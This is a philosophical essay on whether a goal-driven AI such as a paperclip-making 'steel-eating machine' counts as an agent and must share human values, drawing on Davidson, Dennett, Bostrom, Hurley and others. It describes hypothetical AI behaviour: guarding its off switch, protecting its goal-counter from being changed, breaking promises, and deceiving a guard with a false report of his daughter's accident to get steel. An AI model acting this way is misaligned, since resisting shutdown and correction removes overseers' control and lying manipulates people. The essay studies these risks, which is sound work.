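Two neighbours, Anna and Ben, watch the steel-eating machine and have the mechanic's report on how it works. Anna says that it wants paperclips and believes the bridge contains steel, so it has a reason to mend its furnace and go to the bridge. Ben, who has read Davidson, says that it wants nothing and only gives each plan a number that rises with the predicted count of paperclips, then carries out the plan with the highest number. They agree about every wire in the machine and every movement it makes.

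They should also make many of the same forecasts and take many of the same precautions:

- The machine will turn any steel it can reach into paperclips, and it will try the back gate if someone locks the front one.
- It will mend its furnace when the furnace breaks.
- If its predictions take account of its off switch, it will tend to keep people away from the switch, because it makes more paperclips while it is running.
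- For the same reason, it will tend to protect the part that counts paperclips from anyone who wants to make it count something else.
- The neighbours should keep steel and the power supply out of its reach, and test any similar machine in a closed yard before letting it out.

Bostrom argues that people could predict some of this behaviour even if they knew almost nothing about a machine's final goals. Staying switched on helps with nearly any goal, so a very intelligent agent will probably see that it has a reason to stay on. Ben can't say that the machine has reasons, but he can say that it stays on in most of the plans that lead to many paperclips, so a machine that selects plans by counting paperclips will usually select a plan in which it stays on.

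Other forecasts assume that a machine that wants things will react as a person would. Anna might worry that the machine will resent working without pay and take revenge. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects such forecasts because a machine can be highly intelligent without humanlike emotions. Ben would never make this forecast, and Anna shouldn't either without more evidence, since wanting paperclips doesn't imply resenting anyone.

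Ben has more reason to worry than Anna in one respect. If Davidson is right, anything that really had desires would share people's leading values. It would probably care about things besides paperclips, and its neighbours could appeal to those. People share one another's leading values and still do terrible things, but others can at least argue with them. Ben thinks the machine is not an agent, so he can't count on any of this. So if Davidson is right, learning that a powerful machine is not an agent removes one reason to hope it will behave well.

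#### Asking it for its reasons

Suppose someone gives the machine a voice, and it says it melted the bridge because the bridge was unsafe. Anna can ask whether it is telling the truth. Ben thinks it is neither honest nor lying, because it has no beliefs to express or conceal. In his view, it made those sounds because they were part of the plan with the highest number. Both should check the bridge, since a machine that wanted only paperclips would also say whatever led to the most paperclips. But Anna can hope to eventually learn its real reasons by asking better questions, while Ben has to rely on the mechanic.

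#### Bargaining

Making a deal seems to require another party that wants something. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a paperclip maximizer captured by a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems. The captor can read the maximizer's program and orders it to make ecosystem preservation its final goal instead. If the maximizer refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the maximizer obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximizer works out that obeying leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its own goal.

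Ben can describe the same events without mentioning wants. The machine predicts what the captor will do, gives a higher score to the plan of obeying, and carries out that plan. Häggström notes that the threat would probably fail against a machine that followed functional decision theory, a controversial theory of rational choice designed partly to protect agents from blackmail. Whether a deal works therefore depends on how the machine selects its plans, and Ben can ask about that as easily as Anna can.

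Ben can't trust the machine to keep a promise, because he doesn't think it can make one. Anna shouldn't trust it either if it only wants paperclips, because it will break any promise when doing so leads to more paperclips. In Häggström's story, the captor doesn't need trust because it can read the program and see whether the goal has changed. The neighbours would have to find a way to check too, or pay the machine only after it had done its part.

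#### Instruction

Anna expects that if the neighbours tell the machine that bridges matter to people, it will understand but not care. Ben thinks the words will affect its predictions, so it might expect people to defend the bridge at night. Either way, explaining why bridges matter won't stop it from melting them. The neighbours would have to change what it counts, perhaps by subtracting a million paperclips from its count for each bridge it damages. An explanation would be more likely to work on the kind of agent Davidson describes, since that agent would already share some of the values that make bridges matter.

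#### Responsibility

Whether the machine wants anything matters most when the neighbours decide whom to blame. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) describes two standard conditions for holding an agent responsible. The first concerns what the agent should have known when it acted, and the second requires that it could respond to reasons for and against the action, including moral reasons. If Ben is right, the machine fails both conditions, so the blame falls on the people who designed it, sold it or left the gate open. If Anna is right, the neighbours could ask whether the machine also deserves some of the blame, though it may fail the second condition if moral reasons never affect what it does. In either case, someone else has to pay for the bridge because the machine has no money.

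The computer scientist Lance Fortnow would agree with Ben. In *Computers Don't Want* (Computational Complexity, 2025), he argues that computers only follow instructions, and that behaviour that seems directed at a goal results from their training and is not evidence of agency. He worries less about AI becoming hostile than about people misusing it or trusting it when they shouldn't. Both worries are reasonable, and if Ben is right, trusting a machine because it doesn't want anything is an example of the second.

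Fortnow also points to Rice's theorem from computer science, which implies that no general method can determine what a program will do from its code. He argues that we shouldn't mistake our failure to understand a program for evidence that it has desires. That is correct, but if we don't understand a program, we can't conclude that it is safe either.

### Whether a system can plan without desires

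A critic might say that Ben has reintroduced desires without admitting it. Ben says the machine mends its furnace as a means of making paperclips. But a means must serve some end, and an end seems to be something that somebody wants. Bostrom defines intelligence partly as skill at fitting means to ends. If that skill requires desires, a highly intelligent system with nothing like desires is a contradiction.

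The critic is right about reasoning as people usually understand it. Davidson's climber would have no reason to go up K2 if she didn't care about the view. But the restated thesis requires only that something search through possible plans and rank them, whether or not that counts as reasoning. A search can rank plans by anything it can measure, just as a navigation program can find the fastest route to Leeds without any desire to go there.

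The critic could answer that the *driver* wants to go to Leeds. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a LessWrong discussion, draws a similar distinction. A system that can work out which action would lead to the most of something need not want that thing, because it might answer the same question equally well about something else. But the steel-eating machine works out only what would lead to the most paperclips and acts on the answer without waiting for a driver, so its count of paperclips does much of what a desire does in a person.

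This counts against Bostrom's wording, because he imagines a system with no clear functional analogue of a desire, and the steel-eating machine seems to have one. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), the philosopher John Danaher finds it hard to imagine an AI without such an analogue. He says it is unclear what would count as one, but guesses that an AI without one is possible.

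However, it doesn't count against the restated thesis. Davidson can accept that a machine might have a part that works somewhat like a desire. He denies that this would be enough to make it an agent, because an agent also needs language, many other attitudes and the right history. A machine with only that part would not be an agent on his view, but it could still melt bridges.

Natural selection has adapted animals to nearly every environment on earth without predicting or ranking anything. Bacteria also become resistant to one antibiotic after another without trying to. But natural selection works by trial and error over many generations, whereas a system that plans could predict that a locked gate would hold and go round the back. So natural selection doesn't show that a system could plan quickly and well without anything like beliefs and desires, and the critic may be right that none could.

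### Whether anything dangerous would be uninterpretable

A follower of Dennett could deny that an uninterpretable system can be dangerous in the way people fear, by finding a way round whatever they do to stop it. A system can do this only if it reliably steers towards some outcome, and then we can predict what it will do by supposing that it wants that outcome. Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. On his view, anything it predicts reliably and extensively has beliefs and desires, so the system is an agent that people can interpret.

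The first half of this argument works well for most machines that people worry about. *Will AIs have human-like emotions?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends predicting a powerful chess program's moves by asking which move would be most likely to win. Another page on that website, *Learning to Want*, says an AI "wants" something if it behaves as though it does, by steering reliably towards certain outcomes and anticipating obstacles. If that is all wanting amounts to, the machine Ben describes wants paperclips, even though he refuses to use the word.

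But the follower of Dennett can't use this conclusion against Bostrom. If the steel-eating machine is an agent, it wants only paperclips, and such an agent is possible according to the *original* orthogonality thesis. A follower of Davidson can't use the conclusion either, because Davidson doesn't accept that being predictable in this way is enough to make a system an agent. Someone could try to combine Dennett's easy test for agency with Davidson's requirement that agents share our values. They would then have to say that the machine is an agent because we can predict what it does by supposing that it wants only paperclips, and also that it shares our leading values, which would lead us to predict something else.

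The first half also fails if a system steers towards something that people can't describe, like whatever the AI in Cappelen and Dever's example had found. Someone who supposed that the system wanted this thing could predict its behaviour, but no human could suppose this, because no human could think of the thing. People might notice only that the system collected steel and electricity and guarded its off switch. It would be dangerous, and they would know enough to try to stop it, but they wouldn't know what it was going to do with the steel. An interpretivist could still call it an agent by appealing to a better interpreter, although the people around the system wouldn't have access to one.

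The second half of the argument is right about one kind of danger. If the part that counts paperclips broke and scored each plan at random, the machine might melt a bridge, then weld a gate shut, then push a car into a river. It wouldn't look for gaps in a fence, so an ordinary fence might hold it. People could also switch it off without much trouble, since it would be no more likely to protect the switch than to do anything else.

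Such a machine could still be dangerous. Wildfires and floods kill people without steering towards anything, and rust can bring down a bridge, though much more slowly than the furnace. The machine with the broken counter would be easier to stop, but in some ways harder to prepare for, because nobody would know which bridge to guard. The damage it did before anyone stopped it would depend mostly on its strength and what was nearby.

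Reliable steering also comes in degrees. If the machine picked a new target at random every morning, it might spend Monday getting round obstacles to making paperclips and Tuesday doing the same for hubcaps. We couldn't predict its whole week from a single goal, but we could predict each day from that day's goal. If it picked a new target every second, attributing goals to it would hardly help us predict what it did, but it also couldn't carry out a long plan. This supports the follower of Dennett, because the machine becomes less cunning as it becomes harder to interpret. However, it could still be dangerous, because it would still have a furnace.

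### Müller and Cannon on intelligence

Müller and Cannon also limit the orthogonality thesis, arguing that the case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control requires *general* intelligence like a human's, only greater. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, or skill at achieving any given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

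Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program called AlphaGo+++. People who worry about AI suppose that it could realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also realize that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think it is arbitrary to suppose that it could realize the first two things but not the third. An ordinary chess program has no information about its power supply. A program that could think about its power supply could presumably also think about whether chess was worth the effort.

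Häggström answers that a system can consider a thought without concluding that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but greater intelligence would make it less likely to believe this. If the Go program uses "better" to mean "leading to more wins", it will consider whether anything is better than winning and conclude that nothing is. Häggström thinks that everything the program works out, including the facts about its power supply, helps it to win, and he sees no need for a separate general intelligence. The steel-eating machine fits this answer, because its predictions could cover power supplies, police and moral philosophy, and it would still select plans by counting paperclips.

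Müller and Cannon's limit concerns what a highly intelligent agent would do with its goals, so it would apply even if everyone agreed that the machine was an agent. The argument from interpretation is about whether a machine has goals at all, and it would apply at any level of intelligence. Müller and Cannon leave open whether a superintelligence without motivation is possible and whether it would threaten humanity, but they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage.

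### Dung on morality

Häggström admits that his answer would fail if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and would then have to act on. Dung considers whether such an agent would have to act on them. A strong version of moral internalism holds that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being motivated to do it. This may seem to imply that a superintelligence that knew the moral truth would have to be motivated to act on it.

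Dung replies that this misunderstands internalism, which is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give good advice but never feel any pull to do what is right. Strong internalists don't deny that such a person could exist, but they say the professor isn't making *genuine* moral judgements. Likewise, a superintelligence could say that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalists would say only that it hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says is "not comforting."

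Ben could say the same if told that the steel-eating machine doesn't really want paperclips. But Dung's internalist denies only that a superintelligence makes moral judgements, while Davidson would deny that an uninterpretable machine has any goals. Dung assumes that a superintelligence would have goals, at least in a thin sense in which talk of goals describes patterns of behaviour. The restated thesis doesn't require goals even in that sense.

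## Which values would have to be shared

Step 2 of the argument about alien goals is the claim that interpretation requires broad agreement in values, and "values" could mean several things here. A householder and the burglar who robs her both know that a locked door won't open without a key. They both want money, enjoy a warm bed and love their children. When the householder complains that burglars don't share her values, she means only that they don't mind stealing. Two agents can share values in at least four ways:

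- They share *norms of reasoning* if they have the same standards for getting from information and goals to beliefs and actions, such as being consistent, following the evidence and taking the means to their ends.
- They share an *instrumental goal* if both want something because it helps them get something else, as the householder and the burglar both want money.
- They share a *final goal*, such as comfort, if both want it for its own sake.
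- They share a *moral value* if both count the same things as right or wrong and let this affect what they do.

A moral value can also be a final goal, since some people care about honesty for its own sake, but many final goals have little to do with morality.

Norms of reasoning have the best claim to be necessary. Davidson, Grandy and Dennett agree that an interpreter cannot understand someone whose attitudes hardly ever fit together. But Davidson sometimes moves too quickly from these norms to other values. His argument that values are objective begins with the norms of rationality. His example is that an interpreter has to treat a speaker as a competent user of "and", and he concludes that good interpretation leads to agreement on values in general. The example supports only the claim about reasoning, because someone can use "and" competently without sharing the interpreter's moral values.

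Davidson's other reason is that an interpreter can identify what someone wants only through objects that affect them both. Shared instrumental goals could meet this requirement. In a power cut, a steelworker and the steel-eating machine might both rush to the same generator. An interpreter could tell what the machine wanted because she would want the generator too if she had a furnace to run. She could do this even though the steelworker ultimately wanted wages and the machine wanted paperclips.

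Agents are likely to share some instrumental goals if, as Bostrom argues, those goals help with nearly any final goal. But this is a prediction about agents, not a condition for being one. Two agents could also want the same thing, one as an end and the other as a means. Bostrom notes that people usually value their own survival for its own sake, whereas an AI might value its survival only as a means. An AI that wanted only paperclips would let someone switch it off if that led to more paperclips.

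The argument for shared final goals is incomplete. On Davidson's view, a machine that wanted warmth would need a desire that works much as ours does, but it doesn't follow that a machine has to want warmth. Lewis does require shared intrinsic values, but only as part of a theory of persons. The case for shared moral values is weaker still, since people understand sociopaths well enough.

### Four imagined systems

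Four imagined systems show where these differences matter. Suppose all of them can talk and have spent years among people, so that Davidson can't reject them as agents simply for lacking speech or the right history.

The *enthusiast* is a robot that likes company, hates damage to its body and keeps its promises. It also wants more paperclips to exist, for their own sake. The *steel-eating machine* values only paperclips for their own sake, but it respects evidence and values steel and electricity as means. The *sorter* pursues something that people have no concept for. So far it has collected a bicycle bell, some moss and a recording of somebody coughing, and it has turned down a second bell that looked identical to the first. The *scatterer* swaps a spoon for a brick, the brick for a glove and the glove for the spoon, and nobody can find a rule in what it prefers.

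| System | Norms of reasoning | Instrumental goals | Final goals | Moral values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast | All | All | All, plus one of its own | All |
| Steel-eating machine | All | Many | None | None |
| Sorter | All, as far as people can tell | Some, such as getting electricity | None that people can identify | None that people can identify |
| Scatterer | None that people can identify | None that people can identify | None that people can identify | None that people can identify |

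Davidson, Grandy and Dennett would all call the enthusiast an agent. Davidson rules out no particular desire, and all the enthusiast's other desires are familiar. Its desire for paperclips is hardly more difficult to explain than some people's desire to collect beer mats. However, it could share many goals with people without those goals having much effect on what it does. If its desire for paperclips always outweighed its affection for its friends, it would melt down their wheelchairs, perhaps with regret. It would then behave like the steel-eating machine whenever steel was involved, even if it agreed with people about almost everything.

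Davidson would probably not count the steel-eating machine as an agent. He says that thinkers share our leading values, and a machine with no human final goals doesn't seem to share them, unless norms of reasoning and a need for electricity are enough. Grandy and Dennett would call it an agent, because people can follow how its attitudes connect and use them to predict what it will do.

The sorter is harder for Grandy. His interpreter can see why it pays its electricity bill and why it climbs a wall to reach some moss. But she can't translate its word for what it is collecting, so she can't predict what it will collect next. Grandy could say that the sorter is an agent whom nobody has finished translating, or he could decline to call it an agent. Dennett can more easily call it one, because an observer who has no name for what the sorter wants behind a locked gate can still predict that it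 will find a way round.

How alien the sorter is depends on what other concepts it has. In *On the Concept of a Conceptual Scheme*, McGinn points out that we can easily understand people who distinguish more kinds of snow than we do, because their way of thinking isn't really alien to us. He argues that we can't conceive of a conceptual scheme that doesn't overlap with ours at all. The sorter falls between these cases, since it understands walls and electricity bills. People might learn the concept we lack from examples, as children learn what counts as a game. If the sorter had no concepts in common with us, we couldn't even describe it as collecting things.

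All three philosophers would deny that the scatterer is an agent, since an interpreter who can't state any of its preferences has no basis for predicting what it will do. But it is surprisingly hard to prove that the scatterer is inconsistent.

### Hurley on what can count as a reason

The scatterer seems to break a rule of decision theory called transitivity, which says that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. It prefers the glove to the brick and the brick to the spoon, yet it swaps the glove for the spoon. In *Natural Reasons* (1989), the philosopher Susan Hurley argues that this rule excludes nothing unless there are also limits on what can count as A, B and C.

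Beesley (2011), in *Making sense of reasons*, sets out her example of someone who prefers apples to oranges and oranges to pears but then takes a pear instead of an apple. This looks inconsistent, but perhaps the apple they liked was green and the one they turned down was red. If both were green, perhaps only one had leaves attached, or the shop had bananas on only one of the occasions. An interpreter can always find some difference between two choices and use it to make the preferences consistent. The interpreter could do the same for the scatterer by supposing that it prefers gloves to spoons only before three o'clock.

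Hurley concludes that interpretation also needs *substantive* limits on what an agent can prefer or treat as a reason, not just limits on how preferences fit together. Some distinctions must be more eligible than others to feature in a preference. These limits can't come from the agent's own preferences, because the interpreter is still trying to find out what those are.

Hurley considers whether the shared values could come from preferences between whole lives, where each life includes the tastes and character of the person living it. If we ignored everything that makes people different, perhaps they would all rank these lives the same way. But choosers with no features of their own would have no reason to compare lives by happiness rather than by what Beesley calls "schmappiness", which is happiness on every day of a life except the 2,011th.

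Hurley's own answer is that values provide the limits. Someone might want a long life, but not if they are in pain, and this makes sense because avoiding pain has value. It makes much less sense to want a long life unless one's birthday fell on a Monday, and in that case to want a life lasting an even number of weeks, because nothing valuable depends on the day of the week or on whether the number of weeks is even.

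This is a good argument that interpreters need more than consistency, but it doesn't show that every agent shares human final goals. A limit on which distinctions an agent can draw doesn't determine which side it will prefer. For example, someone who seeks pain and someone who avoids it both distinguish pain from comfort. Paperclips differ from other things about as clearly as apples differ from pears, so the steel-eating machine's preference seems eligible too. A follower of Hurley could object that the number of paperclips has no value in itself, but that limit is stricter than the fruit example requires. The example requires only a reason to exclude preferences that depend on things like whether the shop has bananas.

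Hurley also thinks that what is valuable depends partly on a creature's nature, including the kinds of choices such creatures make. The limits for a machine might therefore differ from those for people. She argues in a 2003 paper, summarized on the Diversity Reading List's *psychological explanation* page, that animals can have reasons for acting in particular contexts even though they lack full conceptual abilities. Perhaps a machine could likewise have reasons about steel but none about friendship.

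Beesley replies that the limits need not be values. He first considers whether simpler distinctions are more eligible, but a preference can be complicated and still be sensible. A traveller who isn't tired might want to sleep because of an early flight the next morning. That is easier to understand than the simpler preference of wanting to sleep only when one isn't tired.

Beesley then raises the possibility that creatures we can interpret just tend to draw some distinctions and not others, and that nothing further explains this tendency. On his view, an agent can have an occasional ineligible preference without being irrational, as long as most of its preferences are eligible.

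The sorter is a problem for both Hurley and Beesley because neither of their views gives us a way to tell whether it has final goals. All its apparent final goals depend on a category that looks as arbitrary to us as "apples when there are bananas in the shop". It might be drawing an eligible distinction that people can't see, or it might have no final goals.

### People with strange desires

Philosophers have also explored which values an agent would have to share by imagining people with very strange desires. For each desire, we can ask whether it is unintelligible, irrational or merely odd.

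#### The saucer of mud

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines someone who says, "I want a saucer of mud." If we ask what for, he says he just wants it. Anscombe thinks we would keep looking for what appeals to him about the mud. Perhaps it is a symbol, or he finds it delightful, or he wants something to call his own. If he rejects every suggestion, she thinks we can no longer understand his claim to want it.

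*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes two requirements for wanting something. A person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", and this must be one of the real forms of good, even if he is wrong to think that the thing has it. A machine that regarded paperclips as good in themselves could meet the first requirement, but it would fail the second unless the existence of more paperclips is a real form of good.

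For Anscombe, the desire is unintelligible. But we can understand that someone wants a thing without understanding what he sees in it. Suppose the man fills a saucer with mud, puts it on a shelf and is upset when it spills. We would have no idea why he liked it, but we could predict that he would get more. Dennett would call this desire odd. If the man only said that he wanted mud and ignored it when we gave him some, we would have no reason to think he wanted it.

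#### The man who turns on radios

The American philosopher Warren Quinn describes a similar case in *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993). He imagines being in a state that makes him turn on any nearby radio that he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. Quinn thinks this state gives him no reason to turn on radios, because he sees nothing good about having them on.

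The man's behaviour is easy to predict, so it isn't unintelligible in Dennett's sense, but Quinn's description leaves open whether he has a goal or only a habit. If he switched on the radios he passed but never looked for one, the state would be like a tic. If he carried spare batteries and broke into a locked shop to switch on the radios in the window, it would be much more natural to say that he wanted them on. The steel-eating machine is like the man with the batteries. It would be hard to deny that both are trying to do what they do, though Quinn could still deny that they have a *reason* for it.

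#### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit describes a man with future-Tuesday indifference, an example Bostrom uses to separate intelligence from rationality. The man cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday, but when Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would.

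Parfit considers this preference irrational, but he must think we understand it, because otherwise he couldn't tell what was wrong with it. The preference depends on an arbitrary distinction of the kind Hurley wants to exclude. We can probably make sense of it because the man's other attitudes to pain are familiar, which fits Beesley's view that an agent can have a few ineligible preferences.

The man also has a practical problem. On Monday he might book a painful operation for the next day, but at midnight he would start trying to cancel it. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) credits the philosopher Sharon Street with pointing out this conflict between his earlier and later selves. On Monday he might have to lock himself in the hospital to make sure he goes through with the operation. This conflict could make his preferences irrational even on the view that rationality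 depends only on how preferences fit together.

Parfit's objection goes further, because he thinks everyone has a reason to avoid future agony, whether they care about it or not. *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism* (2011) examines his Agony Argument, which uses this claim to attack the view that all our reasons come from our desires. But that dispute is about what the man has reason to want, and both sides assume they already know what he does want.

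#### Coherent eccentrics

Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses "ideally coherent eccentrics", who have bizarre values but make no mistakes of logic or fact. One, borrowed from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible.

Street thinks that a person's reasons depend on what that person already values, so this Caligula would have reason to torture people. She argues that this seems hard to believe partly because we imagine an ordinary person with one horrible taste. Someone who had such values, and no other values that conflicted with them, would be more like an alien than a human being.

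On Street's view, Caligula is intelligible and rational, though his values are extremely abnormal. Davidson might deny that anyone could have cruelty as their only final goal. But we can state that goal, use it to explain Caligula's actions and predict that he will do worse. He distinguishes suffering from comfort as everyone else does, but he prefers that others suffer.

### Whether desire aims at the good

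Someone who agreed with Anscombe might say that Caligula must see *something* good in suffering. In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) denies that people have to see any good in what they want. He considers Davidson the leading defender of the opposite view. In Davidson's example, a cook who adds sage to a stew because he wants to improve the taste could express this desire by saying, "It is desirable to improve the taste of the stew." If desires are judgments about what is good, the principle of charity might require interpreters to find most of them correct, as it does with beliefs.

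Velleman objects that small children want things long before they have the concept of something being worth wanting. A more careful version of the view avoids this problem. On this version, wanting something means *regarding* it as good, just as believing something means regarding it as true, and neither requires thinking about goodness or truth.

Velleman replies that imagining something also involves regarding it as true, but without judging that it is. Belief is a judgment because it aims at truth. If someone believes that it is snowing and then sees a clear sky, she will normally change her mind, but she can go on imagining snow as long as she likes. Velleman sees no evidence that desire aims at the good in this way, and thinks it aims only at what is attainable. People can wish for something impossible but can't desire it in his sense, though they can desire something they know is worthless.

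Agents can even want a thing *because* it is bad. In Milton's *Paradise Lost*, Satan says after his defeat, "Evil be thou my Good." Anscombe suggests that Satan might see good as slavish and inglorious, and value his freedom in refusing to submit to it. Velleman answers that a Satan who wanted freedom and glory would still be pursuing good things, and calls him "a rather sappy Satan." On Velleman's reading, the real Satan wants evil and knows that it is evil.

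Velleman also imagines being in such despair that he smashes crockery because it is an utterly worthless thing to do. If smashing it started to seem good for him, he would stop. Belief has no equivalent, because nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am."

Velleman still thinks an agent needs some standards. Smashing plates makes sense in the light of despair, and he thinks someone who didn't care about what made sense couldn't act for reasons. The philosopher Alex Gregory notes that Velleman denies that we always act for the sake of some good, but seems to accept that we act only in ways we think we have reason to. If Velleman is right, agents need norms of reasoning but no particular final goals.

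Other philosophers defend a connection between desire and the good. Fremstedal (2019), in *Demonic despair under the guise of the good*, sets Anscombe and the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard against Velleman. Someone on their side could ask whether the man smashing plates sees something good in it, even if only a kind of honesty about how bad things are. Gregory (2026), in *The Epistemology of Desire and the Problem of Nihilism*, reviews a book of the same name by Allan Hazlett, who argues that desires can be accurate or inaccurate.

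If Hazlett is right, a desire for paperclips might be inaccurate but would still be a desire, just as a false belief is still a belief. Davidson's followers would have to show that *most* of an agent's desires must be accurate, perhaps because good things cause desires as reliably as rain causes the belief that it is raining.

### Knowing a value and holding it

To *know* a value here means knowing what it favours and how people who have it tend to behave, while to *hold* it means letting it guide what one pursues. Velleman's Satan knows that some things are good but doesn't pursue them. Caligula must know exactly what other people dread in order to frighten them well.

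A system that manipulates people has to know their values. Suppose the steel-eating machine wants a guard to leave the scrapyard gate unlocked. It works out that the guard loves his daughter, is afraid of losing his job and would be ashamed to take a bribe. So it tells him that his daughter has had an accident, and he runs off without locking the gate. If the machine had been wrong about how much he loved her, it would have got less steel. Knowing that he loved her helped it predict what he would do, but it still chose its plan by how many paperclips it expected to make.

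We could tell the difference by looking at a case where nobody's reaction matters. Suppose the machine finds the daughter trapped under a beam, with nobody watching, and helping her would bring it no steel. It would have some reason to lift the beam if it cared about her safety for its own sake, but if it only knew that her father cared, it would have a reason to help only if this led to more paperclips.

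Davidson's view suggests the objection that a machine couldn't understand the guard's values without sharing many of them, because an interpreter has to use her own values as a standard. But the machine might still predict what the guard will do, for example by observing what many parents do when their children are in danger. Davidson could say that this is prediction, not real understanding, but the machine would still have got the gate open.

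Words like "brave" and "generous" seem both to describe people and to express approval of them. In his reply to Hurley, Beesley suggests that the description may be separable from the evaluation. If so, a machine could learn to tell brave acts from cowardly ones without admiring bravery.

Some philosophers doubt that the description in a word like "generous" can be separated neatly from the approval it expresses. They think nobody could apply such words correctly to new cases without seeing the point of the approval. But a person can see the point without sharing the approval. A fraudster who looks for generous people because they are easy to rob may recognize generosity as well as their friends do. He may understand exactly why people admire it and still care about it only as a way to find victims.

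A system could also come to hold a value that it had previously only known about. Bostrom points out that an agent might miss out on useful deals if others couldn't trust it to keep them. It might therefore make keeping its commitments one of its final goals and let others verify the change. If the steel-eating machine did this to get a contract with a steelworks, it would keep its promises even when breaking them would produce more paperclips. It would then share a value that many people hold for its own sake, though it had adopted it only to get more steel.

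## Whether goals can be identified without assuming shared values

Suppose the steelworks manager sees the steel-eating machine make a sacrifice to keep a promise. It may now value keeping promises for its own sake, or it may expect a good reputation to bring in more steel. Watching it for longer might settle which, but no amount of watching would settle every question about its goals, because very different goals can lead to exactly the same behaviour. This is the best argument for assuming shared values. If behaviour can't show what a machine wants, an interpreter needs another way to choose between the possibilities, and she could choose the one that makes the machine most like herself.

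### Trading belief against desire

Every morning a lorry delivers steel to either the north yard or the south yard, and the machine has to set out before it knows which. If it goes north and the lorry is there, it gets enough steel for six boxes of paperclips. If it goes south and the lorry is there, it gets enough for four. If it guesses wrong, it gets nothing. Suppose it thinks the two destinations equally likely and values each box at 1. The expected values are:

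Going north: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3

Going south: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2

So it goes north. Now suppose it has a twin that gives the north yard a probability of only 0.1 and the south yard 0.9. The twin values success in the north at 30 and success in the south at about 2.22:

Going north: 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 0 = 3

Going south: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2.22 = 2

The twin goes north too, by the same margin, but it disagrees with the machine about where the lorry is likely to go, and it has odd desires. It values a box of paperclips about nine times as much on days when the lorry goes north (5) as on days when the lorry goes south (about 0.56).

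The same trick works for any number of acts and states, as long as the acts don't affect which state comes about. Write p(s) for the probability that an agent gives to state s, and u(a, s) for how much it values doing act a in that state. The expected value of the act is the sum of p(s) × u(a, s) over all the states. Now pick any other probabilities q(s), none of them zero, and adjust the values to make up for the change:

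u\*(a, s) = p(s) × u(a, s) / q(s)

When we multiply u\* by q, the q's cancel, so every act keeps its old expected value. We can therefore infer only the products of probability and value from choices, and infinitely many pairs of numbers have the same product.

Offering more choices of this kind doesn't tell the machine and its twin apart. If we ask each to choose between getting one box if the lorry goes north and one box if it goes south, the machine is indifferent because it thinks the two directions are equally likely. The twin is also indifferent, because multiplying probability by value gives about 0.5 for both options (0.1 × 5 and 0.9 × 0.56).

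Letting them learn doesn't help either. Suppose both hear an engine noise that is twice as likely on days when the lorry goes south. The machine now gives the south yard a probability of two thirds, so going north is worth 2 and going south about 2.67. The twin becomes about 95 per cent sure of the south, so going north is worth about 1.58 and going south about 2.11. Both change their minds and go south, which for each is worth a third more than going north.

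An interpreter could tell the machine and its twin apart if they could influence where the lorry went. On days when both yards offered the same amount of steel, the twin would pay the driver to go north and the machine would not. Without such a test, she could look at what they have seen. If both have watched a thousand deliveries, about half of them to each yard, and she assumes that they learn from experience roughly as she does, then neither should put the probability of a delivery to the north yard at 0.1. With the probabilities close to 0.5, the machine's choices show how it values the two outcomes. She could also assume that a box of paperclips is worth the same wherever the lorry goes, as some standard theorems in decision theory do. Neither assumption requires her to want paperclips herself.

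### Natural contents and reasonable beliefs

Beliefs about lorries are easy to check against a record of deliveries, but Lewis shows in *New Work* that the same kind of exchange can involve whole possible worlds. Two worlds could give someone the same evidence and lead them to behave in the same way, even if one is ordinary and in the other everything out of sight is horrendously nasty. If an interpreter swaps both the probabilities and the values she thinks the person assigns to these worlds, her account will fit everything the person does as well as before. She could therefore attribute to a sensible person mad beliefs and vile desires whose effects on behaviour cancel out.

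In *Representational Scepticism*, Williams (2016) describes Karl, who sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw and hits the near end so that they fly up and he can catch them. Karl might believe that he lives in an ordinary world and want to be rich in it. Or he might believe that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, want to be rich in a world like that, and not care whether he would be rich in an ordinary one. Either combination of belief and desire explains why he hits the seesaw.

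Williams proves that such swaps always preserve Karl's choices if Karl follows Jeffrey's decision theory, which Davidson also uses, and the worlds differ only in things he can neither perceive nor affect. Lewis's simple swap can fail in causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, but Williams describes a more elaborate swap that works.

Some theorems derive a person's beliefs and desires from their preferences, but they require preferences about almost everything, including things nobody can choose. Williams gives the example of whether a fly on Alpha Centauri dies. Davidson's interpreter starts by knowing which of any two sentences a stranger would rather have true, which is more than she could learn from his ordinary choices.

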